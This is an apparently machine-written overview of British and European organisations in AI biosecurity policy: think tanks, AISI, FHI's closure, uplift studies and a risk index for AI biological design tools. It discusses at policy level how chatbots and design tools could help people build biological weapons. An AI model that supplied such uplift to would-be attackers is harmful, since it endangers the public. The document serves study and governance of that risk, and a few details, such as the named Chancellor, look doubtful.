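# UK and European organisations in AI and biosecurity policy

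## The organisations, the risk and the terms

AI biosecurity policy deals with the risk that artificial intelligence will help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, and with what governments and companies can do about it. A fairly small set of organisations works on it in Britain and the rest of Europe. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, advise from outside government. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) also did so until the university closed it in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models, and the European Commission's AI Office oversees the EU's rules for them.

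Four other bodies track scientific developments that bear on arms control: Spiez Laboratory in Switzerland, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London. The most important treaty for their work in this area is the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has banned biological weapons since 1975. Much of the advice that all these bodies give is private, so their influence is harder to trace than their publications.

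### The worry

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude can explain published science to anyone, at whatever level the person asks for. The fear is that, by widening access to existing knowledge, chatbots will help someone with bad intentions and little training get further than would have been possible with a search engine and a library. In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Sophie Rose, then CLTR's senior biosecurity policy adviser, suggested that a chatbot could stand in for a senior colleague in the laboratory. When cells fail to grow for no obvious reason, researchers usually ask such a colleague, and those without one often get stuck.

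AI-enabled biological tools are a different sort of software. Their makers train them on biological data, and the tools predict or design things like proteins and genomes. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape, is the famous one. Here the fear is about experts: a tool might let a trained scientist do something that no scientist could do before. Researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute have already used such models to write whole genomes, and 16 of their designs became working viruses that infect bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. Those viruses do not infect people. Rose told the peers in 2024 that engineering a more dangerous pathogen was still a sophisticated job, beyond what she would expect of a biology undergraduate, and that a tool's output was only one piece of information in a long chain of steps. (Analysts argue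 about how sharply to separate the tools from the chatbots, since a chatbot can help a beginner run a tool.)

The subject also includes chemical weapons, and officials often group it under CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). People who work on biological risk often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that killed 13 people by releasing sarin nerve gas on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995, as a Financial Times report in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* recounts. They worry that AI would make an attack easier for the next such group.

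Nobody can say with much confidence how large the danger is. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, the US Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense treats it as fact that language models already give meaningful guidance on engineering pathogens. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, told the Financial Times that scientists had not reached a consensus on the level of risk, though he also thought that scientists and policymakers were unprepared.

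The evidence has changed since 2024, when Rose told the Lords that RAND, an American research organisation, and OpenAI had both run studies and found AI not particularly helpful for planning an attack. By December 2025 AISI was reporting that novices with a chatbot could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models beat PhD-level experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. These findings cover only pieces of laboratory work, and Steph Guerra of RAND told the Financial Times that "you can't test biology end to end".

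### Four terms

Biosecurity means measures against the deliberate misuse of biology, such as a university keeping its culture collection behind a locked door and logging who opens it. Biosafety guards against accidents, for example by requiring students to wear gloves. The British government's phrase "biological security" is much wider. The July 2026 progress report on its strategy, the UK Government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), covers natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. It also includes work on plant pests, listing a prize-winning Chelsea Flower Show exhibit about dogs that detect them among the year's achievements. So when ministers announce money for biological security, such as £1.83 billion for a network of national biosecurity centres, only some of it relates to weapons, and even less to AI.

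Knowledge or equipment is dual-use when it can serve both harmless and harmful ends. A satellite navigation receiver, for example, can guide an ambulance or a missile. In biology the two uses overlap almost completely. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, told the Financial Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make the antidote or the vaccine. Blunt safeguards therefore restrict legitimate users too. Anthropic's Fable model passes most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which is considered safer in those fields, so a chemistry student with harmless questions presumably gets the older model as well.

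Uplift is how much AI improves a person's performance on a task, compared with what they could do using other resources, usually the internet. If 100 beginners try to bake sourdough with help from the internet, perhaps 20 produce a decent loaf. If another 100 of the same ability also have a chatbot, and 30 succeed, the uplift is 10 percentage points, or a factor of 1.5. These two figures can leave very different impressions. Transformer gives AISI's best-known result as a factor, reporting that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for one demanding virology procedure as non-experts with only the internet. A fivefold rise could take success from 1 in 100 to 5 in 100, or from 15 in 100 to 75 in 100, so the factor alone isn't enough to judge how worrying the result is.

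Tacit knowledge is practical skill that written instructions do not fully convey. People gain it through practice and by working beside others who have it. A baker uses it to feel when dough is ready, and Rose's senior colleague uses it to guess what has gone wrong by looking at the failing cells. If weapons work depends heavily on such skill, as sceptical security scholars argue, a chatbot that only supplies text will help less than its exam scores suggest.

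### Who does the work, and who pays

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), once called Alpenglow according to its entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, has its office in Whitehall and says it offers the government "extra hands". In 2023 it had nine staff and planned to have fifteen by 2025, according to a donor's profile, Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*. In January 2026 it was recruiting two biosecurity policy managers and someone for a more senior biosecurity post. CLTR's job advertisement, *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, gives a fair picture of the work of such a think tank: about 60% of the time goes on developing policy and about 25% on dealing with officials and other outsiders, which includes answering requests from government and evaluating its plans.

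CLTR calls itself independent and non-partisan. Its largest known grant, described in Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience general support*, is £4 million over three years, with a promise to match up to £3 million more. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving, made the grant under its programmes on AI risk and biosecurity. CLTR had already received over $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund by June 2022, according to the EA Forum. These donors already thought extreme risks important, and CLTR would probably not exist otherwise, but the grants do not show that donors dictate its conclusions.

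CSER is a research centre at the University of Cambridge, and biology is only one of its subjects. The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and early investor in Anthropic, set it up in 2012. A $1 million grant, which the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* describes, let it fund a five-year post for a director, and Matthew Connelly took the job in July 2023. He has since left, and the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* describes him as the centre's former director.

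The people and organisations in this field are closely connected. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and has supplied much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, so he has backed both CSER and CLTR, directly or indirectly. When Rose gave her evidence in 2024, the first peer to question her was Lord Rees, CSER's co-founder. The UK Government's *UK Biosecurity Leadership Council (closed)* lists both centres among the council's members, alongside people from Google DeepMind, GSK and AstraZeneca. It is hard to credit a policy to any one adviser, because the advisers had been talking to each other.

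The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It says it has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put the whole workforce at roughly 100 in May, which looks low, since the institute's figure excludes policy and operations staff. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, is interim director. The chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser, so the institute's findings can reach him directly.

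The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reported that it would still work on chemical and biological weapons. Its Chem-Bio team includes virologists, bacteriologists and machine-learning engineers. In another job advertisement, *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, the institute promised in August 2026 to "hugely scale" the team's work over the following year.

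In late October 2026 the government announced another body, the AI Biosecurity Lab. According to the government's description, reproduced in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the lab is an independent non-profit with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' share comes mainly as credits for using their own models, plus access and technical support, so it is worth less to the lab than the same sum in cash. The government's text lists the initial work as earlier detection of outbreaks and faster development of vaccines and treatments. It does not mention testing chatbots, though Hindustan Times reported that the lab would also make sure AI does not help anyone build a biological weapon. Testing chatbots appears to remain the job of AISI, which gets an additional £120 million in the same package, according to Eastern Eye's *UK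 to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

The EU AI Office is the only one of these organisations that can enforce rules on AI companies, under the EU's AI Act, so the others have to rely on persuasion.

| Organisation | Seat | Founded | Legal form | Main funders | Whom it advises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | London | By 2021, first as Alpenglow | Non-profit think tank | Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving); Survival and Flourishing Fund | Chiefly the UK government |
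| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk | Cambridge | 2012 | University research centre | Future of Life Institute and private donors, among others | Academics, technologists, policymakers |
| Future of Humanity Institute (closed April 2024) | Oxford | 2005 | University research centre | Open Philanthropy and other donors | Academics, policymakers |
| AI Security Institute | London | 2023 | Research body inside a UK ministry | UK government | UK ministers and officials, allied governments, AI companies |
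| AI Biosecurity Lab (announced October 2026) | UK | Not yet open | Independent non-profit | UK government; model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic | UK health, animal health and defence laboratories; life-science firms |
| EU AI Office | Brussels | 2024 | Part of the European Commission | EU budget | The Commission and member states; it also supervises AI companies |
| Spiez Laboratory | Spiez, Switzerland | 1920s | Government laboratory | Swiss federal government | Swiss authorities, treaty bodies |
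| UNIDIR | Geneva | 1980 | Autonomous UN institute | Mostly voluntary contributions from states | UN member states, diplomats |
| SIPRI | Solna, near Stockholm | 1966 | Independent foundation | Swedish government grant; project funders | Governments, researchers, the public |
| VERTIC | London | 1986 | Non-profit charity | Government and foundation grants | States that are putting treaties into national law |

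### Main events, 2018 to October 2026

- July 2018: the UK government publishes its first Biological Security Strategy.
- June 2021: CLTR publishes *Future Proof*, its proposals on extreme risks.
- June 2023: the UK government publishes a new Biological Security Strategy, which aims at resilience by 2030.
- November 2023: Britain launches the AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley Park summit.
- January 2024: the European Commission decides to set up the AI Office.
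- April 2024: the University of Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act enters into force.
- October 2024: the UK government issues guidance on synthesis screening, the checking of orders for made-to-order DNA and of the customers who place them.
- January 2025: DSIT renames the Biosecurity Leadership Council the Engineering Biology Responsible Innovation Advisory Panel.
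- February 2025: about 25 experts meet beside the Paris AI summit for the workshop in RAND's *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*.
- February 2025: the AI Safety Institute becomes the AI Security Institute.
- July 2025: the European Commission publishes the Code of Practice, a voluntary way for makers of general-purpose AI models to meet their duties under the AI Act.
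- July 2025: the UK government publishes its first progress report on the 2023 strategy, according to the UK Government's *Biosecurity Frontiers Competition Slides* (2026).
- December 2025: AISI publishes its first Frontier AI Trends Report.
- July 2026: the UK government publishes its second progress report on the strategy.
- October 2026: the Chancellor, John Healey, announces a £165 million National AI Biosecurity Initiative that includes the new lab, as WAM's *UK to invest £100 mn in 'world first' AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) reported.

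## Oxford's biosecurity researchers before and after the Future of Humanity Institute closed

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) studied threats to humanity's long-term survival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it with three years of funding, and it ran for nineteen years. It is best known for its work on artificial intelligence, but it also had a biosecurity team. By 2023, before the institute closed, people from that team were advising the British government from other organisations.

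The team had also done a lot of advising while at Oxford. According to *Biosecurity Research Group*, a web page from the Future of Humanity Institute's active years, FHI researchers consulted for the US National Academy of Sciences and the UK Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, and ran safety and security for iGEM, a student competition in genetic engineering. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, adds in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the team often dealt with police, biotechnology enthusiasts and diplomats at the Biological Weapons Convention. When covid arrived, team members turned to forecasting and to measuring which restrictions worked.

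### What preventing extinction is worth

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, asked whether it makes sense to spend money on preventing a biological attack that kills everyone, given how unlikely one is. They worked out the cost of saving one year of one person's life:

cost per life-year = C ÷ (N × L × R)

C is the cost of a protective programme, N is the number of attacks expected in a century, L is the years of life lost in each attack, and R is the fraction of the harm that the programme prevents. The programme would bring every country's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards, at a cost of about $250 billion over a century. They used a World Bank estimate that this would prevent at least 20% of pandemics, and assumed that it would also reduce deaths from ordinary attacks by 20%. They assumed that it would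 reduce the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone trying to kill everybody would presumably design the weapon to defeat medicine.

History gave them rough figures for ordinary attacks. It gave them none for extinction, so they estimated the chance in three ways:

- **A survey.** People at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction by 2100 from an engineered pandemic, and 0.05% from a natural one.
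- **Laboratory research.** Working from an American risk assessment, they put the yearly chance that work on dangerous viruses causes a global pandemic at between 0.016% and 0.8%. They then guessed that 1 such pandemic in 10,000 would finish humanity off, a figure they call "somewhat arbitrary".
- **Extrapolation.** In past chemical and biological terrorism, a tenfold rise in deaths made an attack about three times rarer. If the pattern continues, about 14 attacks in a million would kill more than 5 billion people. With one attack a year, and a 10% chance that such a disaster ends in extinction, the risk is 1.4 in a million per year. A similar sum for wars gives 0.5 in a million.

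For L, they assumed that humanity would otherwise have 10 billion members for another 1.6 million years, which comes to roughly 10^16 life-years.

| Threat | Expected number per century (N) | Life-years lost each time (L) | Share prevented (R) | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack | 100 | 50–500 | 20% | $25m–$250m |
| Wartime attack | 10 | 5,000–50,000 | 20% | $2.5m–$25m |
| Large wartime attack | 1 | 500,000–5 million | 20% | $250,000–$2.5m |
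| Extinction, from the survey | 0.0005–0.02 | 10^16 | 1% | $0.125–$5 |
| Extinction, from laboratory research | 0.0000016–0.00008 | 10^16 | 1% | $31–$1,600 |
| Extinction, by extrapolation | 0.00005–0.00014 | 10^16 | 1% | $18–$50 |

Even the most pessimistic extinction figure, $1,600, is less than a hundredth of the lowest figure for a large wartime attack. The difference comes almost entirely from the number of future people. Even if the 1-in-10,000 guess were a hundred times smaller, preventing extinction would still be cheaper.

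Millett and Snyder-Beattie also ran the calculation with benefits shrinking by 5% for each year into the future, for readers who don't think governments should count people who might live a million years from now. The survey estimate still looked good, at $1,300 to $52,000 per life-year, since health economists usually consider anything under $100,000 reasonable. The laboratory estimate rose to between $330,000 and $16 million, and the extrapolation to between $190,000 and $500,000, which makes ordinary healthcare better value on both. They maintained that preventing extinction is still more cost-effective than preventing small attacks. That is probably right for the smallest attacks, but the laboratory estimate's upper figure of $16 million is well above their own undiscounted figure for a large wartime attack.

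None of this measures the risk from AI. Millett and Snyder-Beattie said their historical models left out what they thought was the main future danger, technology that lets many more people build advanced weapons. They wanted more research before anyone spent large sums on the basis of such uncertain estimates. They also pointed out that the Biological Weapons Convention was cheap to support. Its support staff of three cost less than $1 million a year, while the convention's chemical counterpart had a budget of about $77 million.

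### When publishing is dangerous

Publishing a dangerous discovery can warn defenders but also show attackers what to do. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018), printed in the 2019 volume of *Risk Analysis*, addresses this problem. It follows Bostrom in defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

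Lewis and colleagues thought the usual debate between openness and secrecy in such cases was too simple, because the danger depends on who might misuse the information. A sophisticated state probably already knows an easy discovery or will soon make it, so publishing it adds little risk and helps defenders. But if the worry is a large number of unskilled people, even an easy discovery may be a step that most of them would never have managed alone.

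Secrecy can also be a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin and said that existing antitoxins did not neutralise it. A journal let them withhold its genetic sequence, which made it hard for other groups to work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. Lewis and colleagues thought that wider disclosure would probably have been better in this case.

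They were warier about a 2001 Australian paper on a modified mousepox virus that killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and the worst case was a threat to civilisation, so they wanted a stronger reason for publishing. The bird flu findings, by contrast, could help people watching for a natural pandemic as well as someone making a weapon.

Lewis and colleagues advised researchers to think about the hazard before doing an experiment, to ask how much the result adds to what is already widely available, and to release it in whatever way helps defenders most compared with attackers, for example by checking who gets access. Researchers who measure uplift from a chatbot now make the same comparison with what is already available. Lewis and colleagues also counted scientific jargon and tacit knowledge as partial protection, but warned that it might not last as science became more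 accessible. A chatbot that turns a technical paper into plain English removes at least the jargon, though they weren't writing about chatbots.

### Why Oxford closed the institute

According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

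Staff blamed bureaucracy for the institute's troubles. Sandberg describes a joke unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. Open Philanthropy gave £13.3 million in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, but much of it remained unspent because the institute could not hire. Bureaucracy also hindered work on disease. Jan Kulveit, who ran a covid forecasting project at the institute, told the journalist Tom Ough that he wanted to extend it to the whole world and had an offer of money. According to Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, the university found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers.

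The university's statement described the closure as the result of a regular review of how it organises research, and acknowledged the institute's "important contribution to this emerging field". When Ough sent detailed questions, the university replied with the same statement. Bostrom told him the university had said it was closing the institute because it lacked the capacity to manage it.

The faculty's side of the story comes mostly from former FHI staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a former administrator, wrote that the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote in his resignation letter that Bostrom put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that the institute neglected university politics and made serious communication mistakes.

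In 2023 the university suspended Bostrom while it investigated his 1996 email about race and intelligence, which he called disgusting. It accepted his apology as sincere and told him it did not consider him a racist. According to Bostrom, the university said the email had nothing to do with the closure. Neither side has given the quality of the biosecurity research as a reason for the closure.

### Where the researchers went

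Two of the best-known members of the biosecurity team had other posts well before FHI closed in April 2024. *Response to the UK Government's refreshed Biological Security Strategy (BSS)* (Rose, Nelson and colleagues, June 2023) lists Cassidy Nelson at CLTR. It lists Piers Millett at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), which works on synthesis screening, with a continuing Oxford affiliation. So the closure can't have caused either move. The hiring freeze may have, and Sandberg blames it for the loss of lead researchers. But FHI had always expected most people to leave. It gave them contracts of two or three years and offered an extension to only about 30%.

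Nelson, for example, took this kind of knowledge from Oxford to CLTR. At Oxford she had been lead author of the institute's evidence to a British biosecurity inquiry. She and her co-authors warned that biological risks were growing in both likelihood and impact. At CLTR she responded to government policy on the same subject. The team's work consisted largely of papers, calculations and advice, so she could do it without Oxford's laboratories, and CLTR already existed, with donors who cared about the same risks.

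In 2020 she and Sandberg published a model that breaks a biological attack into a chain of steps, from the first bad intention to the release, so that an analyst can ask who could complete each one. After the institute closed, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) used that chain to examine where AI might make a difference.

Jade Leung, now at the AI Security Institute, holds the most powerful post, and she came from the AI side. She was in FHI's AI governance programme when it began in 2017, and the programme became an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI, in 2021. She also co-wrote a 2020 paper with Gregory Lewis about tracing an engineered pathogen to the laboratory that made it. A full account of where the team went would have to include Lewis and Jonas Sandbrink, another Oxford biosecurity researcher. Without dated records of their later posts, two moves are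 too few to support a generalisation about the whole team.

Some people stayed in Oxford. By late 2024 Toby Ord, an FHI philosopher who wrote a book on existential risk, was working on AI governance at the Oxford Martin School, according to Ough. Oxford researchers also co-wrote a 2026 study of how much AI helps novices with biology. The university therefore still takes part in research on AI and biosecurity, though co-writing a study is much less than keeping a permanent team that officials can consult.

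### Wider influence or one small network

FHI's alumni prefer to see the dispersal as a success. The closing statement describes a "vibrant ecosystem" of organisations that now study the institute's questions, and Ough credits FHI with helping to shape government biosecurity policy. This view has some merit. No Oxford research fellow had Leung's access to the Prime Minister, and several junior researchers had also spent time on secondment in government. But Nelson and Millett, the two biosecurity specialists with documented moves, went to organisations that can only advise, so they got closer to officials without gaining formal power.

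The less flattering interpretation is that a few like-minded people now advise the government through several organisations. CLTR's *Future Proof* had eleven authors, at least five of whom had worked at FHI (Ord, Leung, Nelson, Lewis and Millett). The 2023 response had six authors from CLTR, IBBIS and CSER. They had already met the officials writing the strategy at a series of roundtables, and they praised it for including things their organisations had recommended, some of them in *Future Proof*. Ó hÉigeartaigh, the former FHI administrator, was CSER's founding executive director. Open Philanthropy was FHI's most important funder and has been a major funder of CLTR.

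An official who hears the same advice from three such organisations could easily mistake it for three independent opinions. If the organisations share a wrong assumption, for instance about how much weight to give to extinction, consulting all three won't reveal it.

Still, the researchers signed the 2023 document jointly and listed their affiliations at the top, so readers would not have counted it as three separate documents. Most of their recommendations also don't depend on concern about extinction. Someone worried only about the next covid could support milestones for the strategy's goals and rules for checking DNA orders. The researchers also urged the government to consult more widely, including with social scientists and professional risk managers, which suggests they weren't trying to keep the advisory role to themselves.

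The evidence for a small network is stronger than the evidence that the closure gave biosecurity researchers more power. The network is also older than the closure, since *Future Proof* came out three years earlier and Ó hÉigeartaigh was helping to start CSER in 2012. Oxford's decision removed a place where these people could spend years on questions that no official had asked yet, and where younger researchers could learn from them.

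## Assessing how AI changes biological risk

To act on a warning that AI might help someone make a biological weapon, officials need to know which software is worrying, whom it would help, and what it would help them do. Researchers at Oxford and CLTR have worked on these questions since 2023. Cambridge's CSER began earlier and studied a broader field, asking groups of experts to rank new developments across all of bioengineering.

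### Wider access and a higher ceiling

Much of the later work starts from a distinction that Jonas Sandbrink drew as a doctoral researcher at Oxford. His paper *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) separated large language models, the technology behind chatbots, from "biological design tools", which use AI to help design proteins or other biological agents. In his view, language models mainly give more people access to abilities that experts already have, while design tools mainly increase what experts can do and the worst harm they could cause.

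The risk can be compared to burglary. Suppose ten people in a town can pick an ordinary lock and nobody can open the bank's vault. A lock-picking teacher might raise that number to a hundred, but still nobody could open the vault. A new drill might let one or two of the original ten into the vault. If the town gets both, and the teacher also explains how to use the drill, a hundred people might get in. Sandbrink singled out this combination of wider access and greater capability as something to watch closely.

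Sandbrink argued that a chatbot might teach better than a search engine because it can combine many sources, adjust an explanation to a beginner and point out problems the beginner didn't know to ask about. He thought this might have mattered to Aum Shinrikyo, whose chief scientist was a trained virologist but misunderstood basic facts about his material. A chatbot could also help someone plan a project and troubleshoot failed experiments. In the longer term, AI might do much of the scientific work itself, so a small group would have less need for a large team. Sandbrink said the difficulty of coordinating such teams in secret had limited the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes.

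He treated whether chatbots can convey tacit knowledge as an open question, and thought the answer depends on the kind of knowledge. A chatbot cannot make up for a lack of muscle memory, such as a steady hand with a pipette, unless a laboratory robot does the handling. But someone could put small, unrecorded tweaks into words, and a chatbot might then pass them on. He thought chatbots could also help with problems that normally require people from several specialisms.

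Sandbrink thought the risk from biological design tools came mostly from skilled groups and governments. The United States left its 1960s biological weapons out of its war plans, partly because they might have harmed friendly troops. He argued that governments might find such weapons more attractive if AI made them more predictable. He also expected the tools to weaken controls that rely on lists of known organisms and sequences.

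The distinction is useful to a minister because different people make the two kinds of software. A few companies train the leading chatbots at great expense, so a government can ask them for tests before release, as Sandbrink recommended. Design tools often come from university groups that let anyone download them, and nobody can recall a tool after its release. In *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, a presentation for RAND Europe, Zakaria (2026) noted that many of these tools need only modest computing power and public data, so export controls on advanced chips would do little to stop them. In *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Halstead argued that the tools may be more dangerous than chatbots and will probably need their own policy.

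The distinction between language models and specialised biological tools has become less clear since 2023. Zakaria warned that rigid categories miss the risks that arise when the two are combined, for instance when a chatbot plans the work and runs a biological tool repeatedly. Sandbrink had expected something like this, and thought that language models might one day outperform specialised tools at design. He also called the risks "still largely speculative", and his paper categorises possible dangers without estimating their size.

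### From a chain of steps to a method

CLTR tried to be more specific in its 2023 report by Sophie Rose and Cassidy Nelson, *AI-Facilitated Biological Weapon Development*. The report uses a chain of steps like the one in Nelson's Oxford model and considers whether AI tools would help at each step. In *Report launch*, Nelson and Rose explained that without such detail people could overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. Governments can also use the chain to look for the step where an obstacle would do the most good.

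Rose and Nelson also sorted AI-enabled biological tools into subcategories. For each, they considered what the tools could do, how mature those capabilities were and which applications carried a high risk of misuse. This gives officials a list of capabilities to watch, which should stay useful longer than a list of products.

Richard Moulange and colleagues developed this into a method in *Capability-Based Risk Assessment for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (2024). As the title suggests, the assessment starts with what a tool can do and leaves aside who might want to misuse it. Rose had described a similar approach to the Lords Science and Technology Committee that April. She wanted a government team to work out what AI models could do and how dangerous each ability would be in different hands, since a well-resourced terrorist group can do far more with the same software than an average person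 can. The team would repeat the exercise at intervals as a "temperature check". She also wanted it to measure uplift, and warned that this would need access and cooperation from the companies.

CLTR proposed assessing biological tools by reading the scientific literature and consulting experts. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, said that evaluations, the direct tests that developers and governments run on chatbots, were not yet a practical way to assess these tools. One difficulty is that an examiner can mark a chatbot's answer straight away, while finding out whether a protein design works may take weeks of laboratory work, which nobody wants to do on a dangerous design. Reading papers is safer and cheaper, but the assessor then depends on what developers have chosen to publish about their tools.

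### The Global Risk Index

In 2025 CLTR and RAND Europe published the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, which applied this approach to the whole field. RAND's *A new risk index to monitor AI-powered biological tools* presents it as a step towards an early warning system for governments, built on Rose and Nelson's categories and on the method of Moulange and colleagues. The team began by defining eight categories of tool:

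- viral vector design (vectors are viruses that scientists modify to carry genes into cells, as in gene therapy)
- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- genetic modification and genome design
- prediction of a pathogen's properties
- prediction of how a pathogen and its host interact
- modelling of the immune system and vaccine design
- design, simulation and automation of experiments

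The team then looked for tools in every category. According to Zakaria, it found 890 through a literature search, another 196 through expert suggestions and 45 more through a targeted search, for a total of 1,131 tools from 76 countries. (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) gives a total of 1,107, and notes that developers released almost as many tools in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined.) The team judged that 367 might have capabilities at the frontier of the field, and chose 57 of these to score, aiming for a mixture of tasks, designs and capabilities that could matter for misuse.

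For each of the 57, assessors judged how much its capabilities would help with misuse, how mature it was, and how easily people could get it. They combined these judgements into one of three results.

| Result | Tools | Share of the 57 | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action ("Red") | 13 | 23% | Urgent, deeper assessment |
| Consider action ("Amber") | 15 | 26% | Follow-up, case by case |
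| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% | Periodic monitoring |

As a hypothetical example, suppose a university group releases CrumbPredict, which predicts how a change to one protein in baker's yeast will affect the rise of a loaf. It would be classed under protein engineering. It would probably not reach the final 57, because it is far from the frontier, but if it did, an assessor would rate its capability for misuse as negligible, because it was trained only on data about one harmless yeast. Its maturity would be rated high because bakeries use it every day, and its availability would be rated high because anyone can download it free.

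CrumbPredict should still end up among the tools that require no immediate action. Maturity and availability matter because they make a worrying capability easier to use, and CrumbPredict has no such capability. If a tool could predict something dangerous about a virus, being free to download, as CrumbPredict is, would be a reason to move it up the scale.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, says that 8 of the 13 high-risk biological AI tools (61.5%) are fully open source. It also cites a separate study in which only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Anyone who has downloaded an open tool can keep using it whatever its developer or a government decides later, so adding a login requirement to those eight tools would not stop people who already have copies.

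The 23% applies only to the 57 finalists, which the team chose because they were advanced, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The 13 tools rated Red are about 1% of the 1,131 that the team found, though some of the unscored ones might also deserve a Red. A Red result is a reason to examine a tool properly, but doesn't establish that it would help an attacker in practice. The index recommends, among other things, testing the priority tools directly. In 2024 CLTR had thought such tests impractical for biological tools in general, but testing 13 tools is more manageable than testing a thousand.

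Outsiders can't easily check the scores. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not disclose which tools reached the final 57. They assume this was deliberate, to avoid the kind of information hazard that Lewis and colleagues described. Secrecy seems the right choice, but it leaves a developer who thinks an assessor has overrated a whole category with little evidence to support a challenge.

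The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the Bletchley Park summit and which is written for policymakers, has drawn on the index. The October 2025 update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), reprinted the index's chart of the growth in tools, and the 2026 edition used the index's figures on risk and openness. The think tank gives most of its advice privately, so this is an unusually clear link between its work and a document that ministers receive, though it doesn't show that any minister acted on the figures.

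The index also goes out of date quickly. Zakaria reported that most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* acknowledges that existing assessments are mostly static, and describes a replacement that RAND is building. Software will search for new tools and screen them first, then experts will review the ones that look important. The public will see summaries, and trusted government users will get more detail.

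### Guidelines before regulation

In their 2024 paper, Smith and colleagues made three recommendations to the British government about biological tools. They have fared unevenly.

- **Assess the risks regularly.** CLTR wanted DSIT and AISI to review the literature on the full range of tools, consult experts and repeat the exercise. CLTR and RAND Europe ended up doing a large review themselves, in the form of the index. AISI has since advertised for a researcher on biological models, but the best-known assessment still comes from outside government.
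- **Pay for research on safeguards.** CLTR wanted the institute and UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of British science, to support research on tools that refuse dangerous requests or reserve some functions for approved users. The 3% figure suggests that few developers have adopted anything of the sort. Google DeepMind does restrict AlphaProteo, its protein design system, to selected researchers. Tessa and Anemone (2025), in *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025*, also reported a project on controlled access to biological models, run by the charitable fund Sentinel Bio and the vaccine partnership CEPI. Neither example came from the British government.
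- **Write guidelines for developers.** CLTR wanted DSIT to draft them and ask developers to commit to them voluntarily. DSIT doesn't appear to have done so. In April 2026 Manlangit and colleagues listed four British policy documents relevant to AI protein design: the Biological Security Strategy, its 2025 progress report, the National AI Strategy and a voluntary code on cyber security. None is a guideline for people who build biological tools. They wrote their paper at a three-day hackathon and could have missed something. RAND plans a calculator that would let developers estimate the risk of their own tool and find suitable safeguards, which would do part of the job.

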